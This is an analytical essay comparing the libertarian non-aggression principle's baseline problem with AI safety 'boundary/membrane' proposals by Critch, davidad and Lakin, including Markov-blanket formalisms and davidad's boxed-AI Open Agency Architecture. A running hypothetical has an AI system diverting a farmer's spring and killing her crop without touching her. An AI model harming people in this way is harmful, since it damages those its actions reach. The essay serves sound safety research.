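# Do AI boundary and membrane proposals inherit the baseline problem of the non-aggression principle?

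## Why does the non-aggression principle need to know first who is entitled to what?

The non-aggression principle is a libertarian moral rule that no one may start using force against another person or that person's property, though force in self-defence is allowed. Supporters like the rule partly because it seems to demand little. People with different religions and plans can all follow it, and nobody has to work out what a good life is before deciding that a punch was wrong. Critics reply that the rule can be applied only after someone has settled who is entitled to what and which state of affairs counts as normal.

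Some AI safety researchers now make a proposal with a similar structure: AI systems should respect the boundaries (or "membranes") of people and other agents. A boundary is the layer that separates an agent's inside from its environment and through which influence normally passes. The researchers present respect for boundaries as a minimal safety target that engineers could aim at without first writing down a full theory of human values. Writers on either side have made only scattered remarks about whether the old complaint against the libertarian rule also applies to the AI proposals. Answering that question requires a fairly exact statement of the complaint.

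### The rule, and rights as side constraints

The economist Sanford Ikeda gives a common version of the principle in *The Limits of the Non-Aggression Principle* (Foundation for Economic Education, 2013). It holds that physical violence is legitimate in defence of one's rights, but that initiating violence against another person is wrong and the victim may respond with proportional force. If Jack hits Jill, he is the aggressor, but he may be defending himself if he hits her because she is coming at him with a knife.

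The non-aggression principle is stated in terms of rights, not only in terms of who moved first. The philosopher Michael Huemer, quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Case of Murder* (2013), calls it "a complex collection of principles" that includes prohibitions on theft, assault and murder, and admits that he cannot completely articulate it. The prohibition on theft requires knowing who is entitled to what, because one can describe an assault by the physical acts alone but cannot describe a theft without saying whose property was taken.

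Robert Nozick gave this family of views its best-known philosophical statement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that respect for individual rights is the key standard for judging what a state does, and that only a minimal state that protects those rights is legitimate. Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than as goals to pursue as far as possible. The difference matters when violating one right would do a great deal of good. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* discusses gently pushing an innocent person to the ground to save ten innocent lives. Someone who only wants as few deaths as possible will push her, but someone who treats her right over her own body as a side constraint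 will not, because she has not consented and her body is not a resource for rescuing others.

A side constraint such as "Do not violate rights" can't be applied without a list of rights, though. Nozick supplied his list separately, in what he called the entitlement theory. (The term is now also used for any account of who rightfully holds or controls what, and how they came to.) As Spafford (2023) restates Nozick's version in *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements*, a person is entitled to a holding if it was unowned and she acquired it in accordance with the principles of just acquisition, or if she got it from its owner in accordance with the principles of just transfer. Nozick added a principle of rectification for cases where someone violated the other two. The problem arises when people state the constraint without such a theory and expect it to determine who is entitled to what.

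### The circularity charge

The policy writer Matt Bruenig makes this complaint in *Non-aggression never does any argumentative work at any time* (2013). He imagines walking onto land that another man calls his, and being pushed off. Bruenig does not believe that people can own land, since nobody makes it. The other man calls the push defence because the land is his under his theory of entitlement, while Bruenig calls it aggression because under his own theory it is not. Each is right if his theory is right, and calling the push aggression doesn't show which theory is right. "Aggression" just means violence contrary to some theory of entitlement, and "defence" means violence consistent with one.

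He applies the same argument to taxes. A government takes part of a worker's income and gives it to a retired person. The worker can object that the money belongs to him, which is a claim people can debate. If he objects that the tax is aggression, he is only repeating that claim.

The charge shows that we must settle who is entitled to what before we can judge whether an act is aggression, so nobody can use a judgment about aggression to prove an entitlement. It does not show that the non-aggression principle is false or that private property is unjust, and a convinced libertarian could accept every step of the argument.

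Ikeda, who supports free markets, reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed example. Fred owns an apartment and rents it to Wilma for a year. If he enters during the year without her permission, he is the aggressor, and Wilma has a limited right to use force if he refuses to leave. If she refuses to leave when the lease ends, she is the aggressor, and Fred may enter and use limited force to remove her. So far both accept the same property rules, so the lease and the date are enough to tell who the aggressor is.

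Ikeda then supposes that Fred and Wilma rely on different property rules. Fred relies on regime X, which gives an owner exclusive use and disposal of the apartment. Wilma relies on regime Y, which lets her use it as shelter from dangerous weather so long as she does no damage. Fred removes her by force, which is defence of his property under X but an attack on her under Y. Watching the whole scene would not help an observer decide which it was. Ikeda's extreme example is Kim Jong-un, who could truthfully profess the non-aggression principle within a system that gives him his subjects' labour, and could describe a refusal to work in a camp as aggression against him. Ikeda advises fellow libertarians to stop using the principle as a conversation-stopper until both sides share an understanding of the underlying property regime.

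One way to avoid relying on entitlements is to define aggression by physical contact alone. Bruenig (2015), in *Can you sustain an economic philosophy solely by begging the question?*, calls this "actual" initiation, meaning who touched whom first, and contrasts it with "ideological" initiation, meaning who first did something the speaker considers illegitimate. He describes a society that follows only the contact rule, which he calls Grab World, a name borrowed from the libertarian philosopher Roderick Long. Nobody there may initiate force against another person's body, and everything else is open to everyone. Anyone may take an object that another person has put down, and nobody may use force to keep others off a field, however long they have worked it. Bruenig challenges libertarians to say what is wrong with Grab World on grounds of non-aggression, without assuming ownership.

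Grab World is almost a non-aggression principle without a theory of entitlement, but it still assigns each person a body, an entitlement that hardly anyone disputes. Sheldon Richman, who debated Bruenig in Reason's *Property and Force*, argued that by Bruenig's reasoning, a rapist is an aggressor only if you think the woman owns her body. The contact rule also leaves out some of what most people mean by aggression. The attorney and libertarian writer D'Amato points out that false imprisonment and threats of bodily harm need not involve touching.

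A right over one's body determines little by itself about what a person may do, because people also need somewhere to stand and air to breathe. If others own all the land and air, a person who fully owns her body may do nothing without their permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on libertarianism concludes that self-ownership has no substantive implications without assumptions about who owns the rest of the world.

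### Ana's spring

Suppose Ana farms a plot with water from a spring. The water reaches her through the neighbouring plot, which an AI system manages for its owner. The system can dig a channel on that plot and send the water somewhere else. This would kill Ana's crop, though the system would not touch her, enter her land, threaten her or lie to her.

Under the contact rule, no one has aggressed against Ana. If she climbs over the fence to fill in the channel and a guard drags her away, the guard has initiated force. Any rule that protects Ana better has to cover the water as well as her body, so it needs some standard for who may control water. Theories of natural resources differ on that standard. The following table applies to Ana's case several positions from the Stanford entry on libertarianism and one that Spafford describes. Neither source discusses a case like hers, so the verdicts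 are inferences from the positions.

| Who may control the spring? | Verdict on the diversion |
|---|---|
| Whoever first discovers it, works it or claims it, with no limit on how much | Aggression if that was Ana; ordinary use of property if it was the neighbour |
| Whoever takes it, provided no one ends up worse off than if they had not (Nozick) | If the neighbour is the taker, permissible only if Ana receives enough to cover her loss |
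| Whoever takes it, provided others keep an adequate share | Permissible if Ana still has enough to live on |
| Everyone, in some egalitarian manner | Permissible up to the neighbour's fair share; beyond that the neighbour owes payment |
| The community jointly | Turns on the community's consent, of which Ana's is only one part |
| No one has any claim | Permissible, and Ana may divert the water back |

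Some of these positions have few defenders. The encyclopedia describes joint ownership as implausible, and Spafford rejects the last row because it would let a scavenger carry off everything a farmer had produced and owe the farmer nothing. But even the first row doesn't give a single answer, because discovering, working and claiming are different acts, and three different people may have performed them. In Ana's case, the verdict on the channel depends on who owns what, even though the channel, the water and the dead crop stay the same. We can see this without settling the long dispute over how anyone comes to own an unowned thing.

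### Where the line is, and what the act is compared with

The problem so far has been entitlement dependence, meaning that a rule needs an entitlement theory before it can determine whose boundary lies where. Critics of the non-aggression principle tend to conflate this with a related problem, baseline dependence. Judging that an act harmed someone, crossed a line, or changed anything requires comparing its result with some other state of affairs, called the baseline. A rule has baseline dependence if its verdicts change when a different baseline is chosen.

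Bruenig raises both problems without separating them. The push off the land and the tax on the worker concern entitlement. But in the 2015 piece he also relies on a concession by the libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski. Zwolinski wrote that if I fence a piece of land that had been open to all and announce that I will use violence against anyone who walks on it, I appear to be the one initiating force, since people can no longer move about as they once could. This argument compares people's freedom of movement now with what they had when the land was open. The argument is weaker with a different comparison. If the land had been an impassable bog until the man with the fence drained it, the walkers would lose nothing they ever had, whether or not he is entitled to the land.

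People can also agree on an entitlement and still disagree about which baseline to use. Suppose everyone agrees that Ana has a right that her neighbour's AI system not make her worse off for water. Last year the system cleared a rockfall upstream, and Ana's supply doubled. This year rocks fall again and the system leaves them there. Ana now has half the water she had last year, but no less than she would have had if nobody had ever installed the system. The agreed right does not specify which comparison to make. Fred and Wilma, by contrast, know what the eviction changed and disagree only about who was entitled to use the apartment.

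An answer to one question often contains an answer to the other. Nozick's condition on taking natural resources, in the second row of the table, is part of an entitlement theory, but it also includes a baseline, since nobody may end up worse off than they would have been without the use or appropriation. Critics have objected to this choice of baseline. It sets Ana's compensation at the lowest sum that leaves her indifferent, and the taker keeps the rest of the water's value.

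### The slave case

Philosophers have studied baselines most closely in connection with coercion, because the baseline decides whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Nozick set the terms of this debate in "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that threats and offers have the same logical form, in which one person tells another that he will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing. A robber who will hurt a passer-by unless she gives up her valuables fits this form, and so does a salesman who will supply a holiday if the customer pays.

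A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than a baseline, and an offer if it is not. For the passer-by, that outcome is to keep her valuables and be harmed. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber has made a threat. For the customer, it is to have no holiday, which was already the case, so the salesman has made an offer.

The method relies on the word "normally". Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and each of those adjectives can refer either to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. He saw the ambiguity and built a case around it, which Kiener quotes in *Coercion*. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day he says that he will not beat the slave tomorrow if and only if the slave now does A.

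If the slave refuses his owner's proposal, he is beaten. Compared with the usual course of events, refusing leaves him no worse off, since he would have been beaten anyway, so the proposal is an offer. Compared with the morally required course of events, in which nobody beats or owns him, the same proposal is a threat. Most readers are sure that it is a threat. The case is uncomfortable because the descriptive baseline, the usual course of events, seems to need no moral theory but gives the wrong answer.

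Nozick proposed that when the usual and the moral course of events diverge, the baseline should be whichever the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave prefers the moral course, in which he is not beaten, so he has received a threat. But this rule does not always favour the moral baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 says that he will now do so only if the addict also performs some disagreeable task. Let us suppose that morally he should supply no drug at all. The addict prefers the usual arrangement, and compared with that, the new condition is a threat.

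Michael Gorr later asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the two baselines diverge, and proposed that they decide every case. The Stanford entry on coercion objects that workers would prefer pay without work and customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's account an employer who proposes to sack a shirker is making a coercive threat. For Alan Wertheimer, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which he often took to mean that it would violate her rights. It coerces only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This account handles the slave case well, but it sets the baseline with a theory of rights, so the baseline again depends on who is entitled to what. According to Kiener, critics of moralised accounts accuse them of circularity, much as Bruenig accuses the libertarians.

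David Zimmerman kept a statistical baseline, the usual course of events, and called it morally neutral. To catch some of the bad cases this baseline misses, he added that an offer can also be coercive if the person making it actively keeps the recipient from a better situation. That would presumably cover a slave owner. Harry Frankfurt noticed that the statistical baseline has difficulties even where nobody is being wronged. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer.

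The same argument applies fairly directly to Ana's case. Suppose the AI system tells her that the water will keep flowing if and only if she pays a monthly fee. Measured against the usual course of events, in which she gets water for nothing, this is a threat. If the neighbour is entitled to every drop, then measured against the morally required course it is an offer, and perhaps a generous one. Nozick's tie-breaker goes by the recipient's preference, so it favours Ana, who prefers the free water. But if Ana first says that she will fill in the channel unless the neighbour leaves the spring alone, the neighbour is the recipient and prefers a different baseline. If the system digs without proposing anything, there is no recipient whose preference could break the tie.

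### Existing holdings as the neutral case

Slavery was a property regime, which is a reason to be wary of taking the baseline from whatever holdings the law protects. A status-quo baseline treats existing holdings, habits or powers as the normal case. People can easily adopt one without noticing, and two American legal writers became known partly for showing where others had done so.

The economist Thomas Nixon Carver held that a government protecting property merely prevents non-owners from using force against owners. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), Robert Hale replied that the law forbids a non-owner to handle the owner's things even when the handling involves no violence. A government that enforces this rule is therefore also using its power to back one side of a peaceful disagreement.

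Hale then traced the consequences through the economy, starting with the purchase of a bag of peanuts. A man pays five cents for the bag because the law will otherwise stop him from eating those peanuts. A worker without property is in the same position on a larger scale. No law forbids him to eat in general, but property law forbids him to eat any particular food that exists, cultivate any field or use any machine unless an owner agrees. He must therefore either work on some owner's terms or starve. Workers and customers push back by withholding their labour and money, and Hale counted that as coercion too. He did not propose to abolish coercion, and he insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. He thought people denied the coercion in ordinary property relations because the word carried a stigma.

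Hale also posed a baseline puzzle about whether a proposal is a threat or a promise. A motorist tells a pedestrian that for a thousand dollars he will take care to stop or steer around him when they meet on the road, and that otherwise he will do nothing to avoid him. In form, the motorist is offering a service for money, but Hale believed that most people would call it a threat, partly because the motorist already has a duty to take care. Whether the proposal counts as a threat then depends on what duties he has. If coercion means pressure by threatening to violate a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition. If the duty is moral, anyone who condemns an act because it is coercive is reasoning in a circle. To avoid this, Hale used "coercion" in a sense that involves no moral judgment and argued separately about whether a given use of it was justified.

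Cass Sunstein applied the same suspicion to constitutional law in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a rule barring bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. The majority found that the rule violated liberty of contract, as Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts. Sunstein argued that the judges were mistaken about what was neutral. According to Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Sunstein's main historical claims are that the Court regarded the common law (judge-made rules on property and contract) as part of nature rather than a legal construct, that it sought to preserve a "natural" distribution of wealth, and that later judges recognized that treating government inaction as the baseline had been an error.

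Bernstein examines these as claims about history, and the judges of 1905 may not have reasoned in quite this way, but the conceptual point does not depend on those claims. A cap on bakery hours looks like interference compared with a world where bakers and owners simply make contracts. But that world already contains courts, contract law and police who protect the owner's title to the oven, so calling it "inaction" leaves out a good deal of state action.

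Under a status-quo baseline, the neighbour's diversion wrongs Ana because it ends a flow she has come to rely on. If the neighbour's channel had been there first, the same baseline would protect it, and Ana would be disturbing the status quo by digging it up.

### What the libertarian replies achieve

Libertarians have answered the circularity charge, and their best replies are better than Bruenig allows. Richman begins by conceding that one needs a theory of entitlement to tell aggressor from defender, and says he knows of no libertarian who would be surprised to hear it. Most people think this way anyway. He borrows an example from Murray Rothbard: if you see one person seize a watch from another, whether that person is the aggressor depends on who owns the watch.

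Richman, writing in Reason, denies that the theory is circular. He says libertarians derive entitlement from the conditions under which human beings can flourish together, not from non-aggression, and that people need secure use of physical objects to flourish. A person is entitled to a parcel of land because it was unowned when she mixed her labour with it. Her taking it without force indicates that she is entitled to it, but isn't what entitles her. If "aggression" and "entitlement" are still defined in terms of each other, Richman considers that harmless. He quotes Roderick Long's remark that "master" and "slave" are defined that way too, as are "parent" and "child", and nobody finds those words empty.

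This breaks the circle, but it also grants the dependence, since the flourishing argument and the rule of first labour now settle what "non-aggression" seemed to settle. Richman admits that they leave much open. He writes that custom will settle the details of a property system, which could well differ from place to place, and water rights are one such detail. He also says that libertarians need not defend every existing title, since many owners got their land through government privilege. He therefore avoids a status-quo baseline, but he has to look into the history of each holding. He fairly objects that an owner may not beat a harmless trespasser, because defence must be proportionate and use the minimum force required. That requirement limits what Ana may do about the channel if it wrongs her, but it doesn't determine whether the channel wrongs her.

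D'Amato addresses a different weak point, the step from a right over one's body to a right over things. He relies on an argument of Long's. When you eat an apple, its matter becomes part of you, and when you carve a branch into a spear, it becomes something like a detachable extension of your hand. The difference is one of degree, so a right over one's body should extend to the things one has worked on. This argument has some force, because it offers a reply to Grab World that does not simply assume ownership, and it explains why stealing Ana's harvested crop feels like an attack on her. But if the difference is one of degree, the argument must also settle how far the right extends. Water already in Ana's lettuces looks much more like the spear than water still running through the neighbour's plot, which she has counted on but never touched. D'Amato himself quotes the anarchist Benjamin Tucker's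 admission that the limit between invasion and non-invasion is not a hard and fast line, and he adds that libertarians justify property in several incompatible ways, from natural rights to Bentham's utilitarianism.

A more systematic reply grants that the non-aggression principle depends on a theory of property, and argues that property and non-aggression both follow from a single commitment to non-interference. If that works, the libertarian no longer needs a separate theory of ownership, and the commitment to non-interference provides the independent justification Bruenig demands. This is probably the strongest answer available to the circularity charge.

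However, it seems to leave the other dependence in place. Interfering with someone means making her activity go differently from how it would otherwise have gone, so we need to specify what would otherwise have happened. Ana is irrigating while the AI system digs a channel on land it manages, and each activity gets in the way of the other. We could say that only the system is interfering because Ana started first, but that uses priority in time to set the baseline, and someone has to defend that choice against a baseline of equal shares or of no use by anyone. A defender of non-interference may well have such an argument, but the idea of non-interference alone doesn't provide it.

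### A test for inheritance

These disputes suggest a test for any rule that promises to protect people without first settling what justice requires. We apply the rule to Ana's spring under each entitlement theory in the table, then under each baseline: last year's flow, the flow without the AI system, and the flow Ana ought to have. A proposal inherits the baseline problem if its verdict changes with the theory or the baseline and nothing in the proposal specifies which one to use.

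By this test, the non-aggression principle on its own has the problem in two ways. Nozick's full theory mostly avoids it, because his principles of acquisition and transfer determine the entitlements and his proviso sets a baseline. But he is then defending a whole theory of justice and can no longer claim to be asking for very little. Grab World also avoids the problem, yet it leaves Ana with a dead crop, so passing the test doesn't show that a rule is good.

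A rule that requires an AI system to respect Ana's "legitimate" boundaries, or to leave her "normal" supply alone, does not select a baseline, because Ana and her neighbour can both accept those words and still disagree about who is entitled to the water.

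## What do the boundary and membrane proposals ask of an AI system?

Words like "legitimate" and "normal" don't settle the dispute between Ana and her neighbour, so the AI proposals try to avoid them. Their supporters define a boundary by how information moves between an agent and its surroundings, which an observer could in principle measure without any opinion about justice. An AI system could then locate the boundary between Ana and the rest of the world before anyone has decided who owns the spring.

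### Critch, davidad and Lakin

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who runs Encultured AI and works part-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, started the current interest in 2022. Between July and December of that year, he published the four posts of his «Boundaries» sequence on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss unfinished work. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes his informal definition of a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions in a physical or abstract space. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. Critch warns that he does not mean just any constraint or social norm. But his examples include fences and national borders, and people fight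 over where those belong far more often than over where a cell ends.

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) sets out the mathematics. It begins with eight problems that he thought a better notion of boundaries would help with. One is how to define "change to the environment" so that designers can penalise an AI system for its side effects. Another is how to define what would have happened if the system had chosen differently. Both are closely related to the baseline problem, so Critch hoped that boundaries would help solve it.

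David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, made boundaries part of a full safety plan in December 2022. Chris Lakin then did much of the explaining and organising, collecting the scattered writing on the subject, writing plainer accounts of Critch's mathematics, interviewing davidad about his aims, and helping to run two workshops in 2024. Lakin prefers the word "membrane" because "boundary" in everyday speech often means something a person sets, like a rule about phone calls after ten, and Lakin means something that exists whether or not anyone has set it.

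In an early version of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin stated the main hypothesis of this work, that most or all active harm from AI forcefully violates the causal separation between humans and their environment. For example, murder violates a physical boundary, and mind control violates an informational one. The premise is that an outsider can observe this separation, and the goal is to specify it formally and have AI systems respect it.

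### Doing without preferences

The usual way to make an AI system safe for people is to have it learn their preferences, but these are mostly hidden, and they change and conflict. Critch's alternative relies on boundaries having a meaning that different observers can check. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he calls the preservation of boundaries a special kind of preference. By the last post in the sequence, which Lakin quotes, he avoids writing that humans prefer to have some boundary respected, because he wants to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". He thinks they probably describe the real divisions in the world better than preferences or utility functions do, at least for getting humans and AI systems to work together.

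Preferences are also facts about the world, and a program's preferences may be readable in its source code. But this doesn't help much with humans. If a person's preferences are hidden inside her, an observer can usually tell where she is more easily than what she wants.

Critch also speculates about why different agents would agree to such a rule. He expects colonies of quite different living systems to develop standard protocols for respecting one another's boundaries, because agents can more easily coordinate on ideas that all of them can understand, such as causation and shared information. He thinks there is a theorem to be found here. As an example, he gives the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence and the report as a code for how it must treat people, including respect for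 their autonomy as a main principle. The example shows that people with many different values can agree to protect autonomy, but it is weaker evidence for the mathematical definition, because scientists have followed the report without needing that definition.

### A short list of prohibitions

davidad's plan, the Open Agency Architecture, would have people build a formal model of the world, with language models helping them to express their wishes in its mathematical language. A powerful AI system would stay in a box, able to affect the outside only through restricted channels, and would produce plans for limited tasks over limited periods. People would take a plan out of the box only if it verifiably met a set of safety criteria, including one against violating the natural boundaries of humans. davidad liked this target because it was "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human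 values. He also thought it more natural than corrigibility, the aim of building a system that accepts correction.

The plan works only if the list of criteria is short enough to write down and strong enough to keep humanity alive. davidad called this assumption the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). In the wording that Lakin reproduces, it concerns features of possible courses of events in the world model. Each feature is a number that is either zero or negative, so it resembles a penalty score, with zero meaning that nothing of the prohibited sort has happened. The hypothesis is that there is a set of such features that humans can understand and that meets two conditions:

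- If all the scores are near zero, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- Keeping all the scores at zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology that is scientifically within reach.

davidad was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because Critch and another mathematician, Scott Garrabrant, had made progress on formalising boundaries. He expected some natural property of events to lie between everything that humanity's idealised values would endorse and the bare rule "Don't kill everyone".

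This target is deliberately limited. According to an explanation that Lakin quotes, davidad thought the plan could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. Cancer happens inside a person's boundary, so a system would have to cross that boundary to stop it.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Lakin suggests that protecting boundaries would cover much of safety but not all of it, and that people would probably have to specify other requirements separately, such as clean water, clean air and a manageably small number of others. davidad agrees. A requirement of clean water would stop the AI system from poisoning Ana's spring, but the system could still divert the spring and kill her crop. To prevent that, the requirement would have to specify how much water, for whom, and compared with what supply.

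davidad describes his ultimate goal in the same dialogue as formalising injunctions against three things: doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, excluding humans from cooperation. He takes the division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. His example of the last is an AI system that can predict humans so well that it would naturally treat them like background characters in a video game. The designers could use boundaries to pick out the humans in the world, and then define a cooperative game in which those humans count as players. He adds that he hasn't thought much about this direction.

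### Critch's definition, step by step

Critch starts with the state of the entire world at one moment, down to the last detail. The next state depends, perhaps with some randomness, only on the present one, which makes the world's history what mathematicians call a Markov chain. He then divides the state into four parts:

- E, the environment, is everything outside the living system.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part of the boundary that the environment mainly controls. We can think of it as the system's perceptions.
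- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls. We can think of it as the system's actions.
- V, the viscera, is the inside.

When a woman reads at a desk, the lamp belongs to E, the state of her retinas to P, her thoughts to V and the movement of her hand to A. Everything must belong to exactly one of the four parts, but the parts need not be separate regions of space.

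In an ideal case, the lamp affects her thoughts only through her retinas, and her thoughts affect the lamp only through her hand. The boundary would then be a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. Critch calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because perceptions carry influence inward and actions carry it outward, and approximate because real boundaries leak. Lakin's examples of leaks are airborne viruses, which affect people in ways they can't control, and brain waves, which escape into the surroundings. Lakin adds that people work to reduce these leaks, much as a bacterium lets substances in through its gates and channels and resists anything that pierces its membrane.

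To measure a leak, Critch uses conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z). This is the average amount, in bits, that learning Y tells an observer about X if she already knows Z. Infiltration, the inward leak, is

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

where t is the present moment and t+1 is the next. Imagine an observer who knows the woman's present thoughts, actions and perceptions and wants to predict her next thoughts and actions. Infiltration is how much better she could predict them if she could also see the environment. If the environment acts on the woman only through her perceptions, seeing it adds nothing, and infiltration is zero.

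Exfiltration is the outward leak:

I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Exfiltration measures how much the woman's thoughts reveal about what will happen outside, beyond what her actions, her perceptions and the environment already reveal. A machine that read her mind and printed the result would produce exfiltration, but a friend who listened to her talk would not.

Critch then describes the living system as making decisions. A decision rule takes the present V, A and P and returns a probability distribution over the next V and A. It leaves out E, so it treats the system as deciding based on what it has perceived and what is already inside it. The rule describes what the system will do, and it can accurately describe a system that decides badly. Critch suggests several ways to measure the rule's error. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly the number of extra bits of surprise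 for an observer who relies on the rule instead of the true probabilities. By this measure, any rule's error is at least as large as the infiltration, because infiltration is exactly the information that a rule ignoring E cannot use. A rule can therefore have zero error only if there is no infiltration.

The last part of the definition requires a living system's decisions to keep its boundary and its own decision-making going. Critch admits that this is somewhat circular, since what survives is the system's particular way of making decisions.

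Survival also depends on the surroundings, so Critch adds a matching "situation rule". It predicts the next E and P without looking inside V, and it stays accurate only if the environment remains hospitable enough. Ana's water probably belongs under this rule. Diverting the spring may cause no infiltration into Ana, but it makes her environment less hospitable. Critch presents hospitality as something an organism needs in order to survive, which doesn't establish whether anyone owes it to Ana.

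Other researchers liked the definition but wanted to change it. Garrabrant called the post his favourite thing he had read on LessWrong in the past year, but he doubted that anyone could divide a boundary cleanly into A and P, since both sides, or neither, may seem to control some parts of it. Critch proposed breaking the boundary into many small features and assigning each one by its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant replied that this might define a division without producing natural categories. He and davidad also disliked the use of a single clock for the whole world. In the dialogue with Lakin, davidad called it "clearly inadequate" and said he would rather use only the order in which events cause one another.

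None of this gives an AI system a way to find the four parts in a real room. Lakin suggests causal discovery, a set of methods for inferring cause and effect from data. A member of a research group that studies agents in this way answered roughly "yeah possibly" when Lakin asked whether these methods could find real agents.

### The measure in bits

To see what infiltration measures, suppose someone outside a system tosses a fair coin, and V, A and P together give no information about the result. An observer who knows all three still has one bit of uncertainty about the coin.

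Now suppose some process copies the result into V. The observer who sees the coin can predict that part of V exactly, while the one who doesn't can only guess, so infiltration is 1 bit.

If the copying goes wrong 11 per cent of the time, the observer's remaining uncertainty about V after seeing the coin is −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89, or about 0.5 bits. Infiltration is the original bit minus this remainder, which is also about 0.5 bits. It is well below 0.89 bits because the observer doesn't know which copies are wrong.

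Finally, suppose the coin first changes P, and at the next step V copies the result from P. In the first step, the coin affects neither V nor A. By the second step, the observer already knows P, so looking at the coin tells her nothing new. Infiltration is zero in both steps, though V ends up with the same bit as when the process copied the coin directly.

So infiltration depends on the route information takes, not on its effects. A true warning and a lie can both reach Ana through her ears without causing any infiltration. The size of a leak also doesn't measure its harm, since one bit copied into her nervous system could decide whether she twitches or her heart stops.

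The measure also depends on how likely the event was. If the coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time, an observer can nearly always guess what the process will copy, so a perfect copy produces only about 0.08 bits of infiltration, and none if the coin always lands heads. Critch defines his quantities for any given probability distribution over the world's histories, so anyone calculating a number has to supply the distribution.

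Critch also lets the user combine leaks from different moments by taking their average, a weighted average, or the maximum. If one bit leaks in during one of ten steps and none leaks in during the others, the average is 0.1 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. An AI system that kept average infiltration low could still cause a brief but severe intrusion.

### Two paramecia

Not every crossing of a boundary is bad. Critch imagines two paramecia, single-celled organisms, named Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open up so that the two can swap DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule keeps working throughout and leads Bailey to open up too, Alex's DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Alex would violate the boundary if it got its DNA in without Bailey's decision rule playing any part.

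Lakin uses a simpler definition, on which a boundary violation is infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. The two definitions can classify the same event differently. The foreign DNA presumably reaches Bailey's inside by a route other than its perceptions, so under Lakin's definition the exchange is a violation even if both cells "agreed" to it. davidad gives the human example of a surgeon who cuts into a patient to remove a tumour. The patient has consented, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation. davidad thinks the solution is a theory of "boundary protocols", rules for when and how agents may open their boundaries to one another. He believes Critch has such a theory in mind and that it would be better than his own approach, but in the 2024 dialogue he says he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

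Critch's distinction between a crossing and a violation is clearly the better one for surgery, but it makes the original promise harder to keep. An observer may be able to find a boundary without knowing what the agent wants, but to tell whether a crossing is a violation, the observer must also know how the agent would decide. In surgery, that means knowing whether the patient would accept this operation from this surgeon today, which is close to knowing her preferences about it. A supporter could reply that the AI system doesn't need to predict her answer because it can ask her and wait. That is a good reply for surgery, but it helps less with the many effects an AI system has on people it never meets.

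The cause of the agent's decision also matters. When the robber threatens the passer-by, the threat reaches her through her ears, her decision rule keeps operating, and it leads her to open her bag. Taken literally, the test that clears Alex would also clear the robber. Critch surely doesn't intend this, and he could add that her decision must not be made under threat. But as the slave case showed, telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline, and the paramecia example doesn't include one.

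### The proposals in 2025 and 2026

The two workshops took place early in 2024. The first explored what people might want to do with boundaries. The second, in April, brought together more mathematicians to settle on a model definite enough to use, but they didn't agree on one. After a talk about control theory, the study of how a system keeps some quantity where it should be, most of the group turned to that instead. The participants produced several separate write-ups, including Topos' *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), and the organisers noted that further work might move far from Critch's four-part division.

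People use "boundary" both for physical boundaries, such as a skin, and for the range of conditions in which an agent can keep going. Participants in the April meeting thought these were different enough to need different names. Ana's skin is a physical boundary, while the amount of water her farm needs belongs to the range of conditions. The AI system's channel affects only the water.

Since then the explicit work on membranes has slowed. Lakin, under the username Chipmonk, gathered the main posts in *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*. The latest is from October 2024. But people still cite Critch's definition, and LessWrong posts linked to it as late as June 2026.

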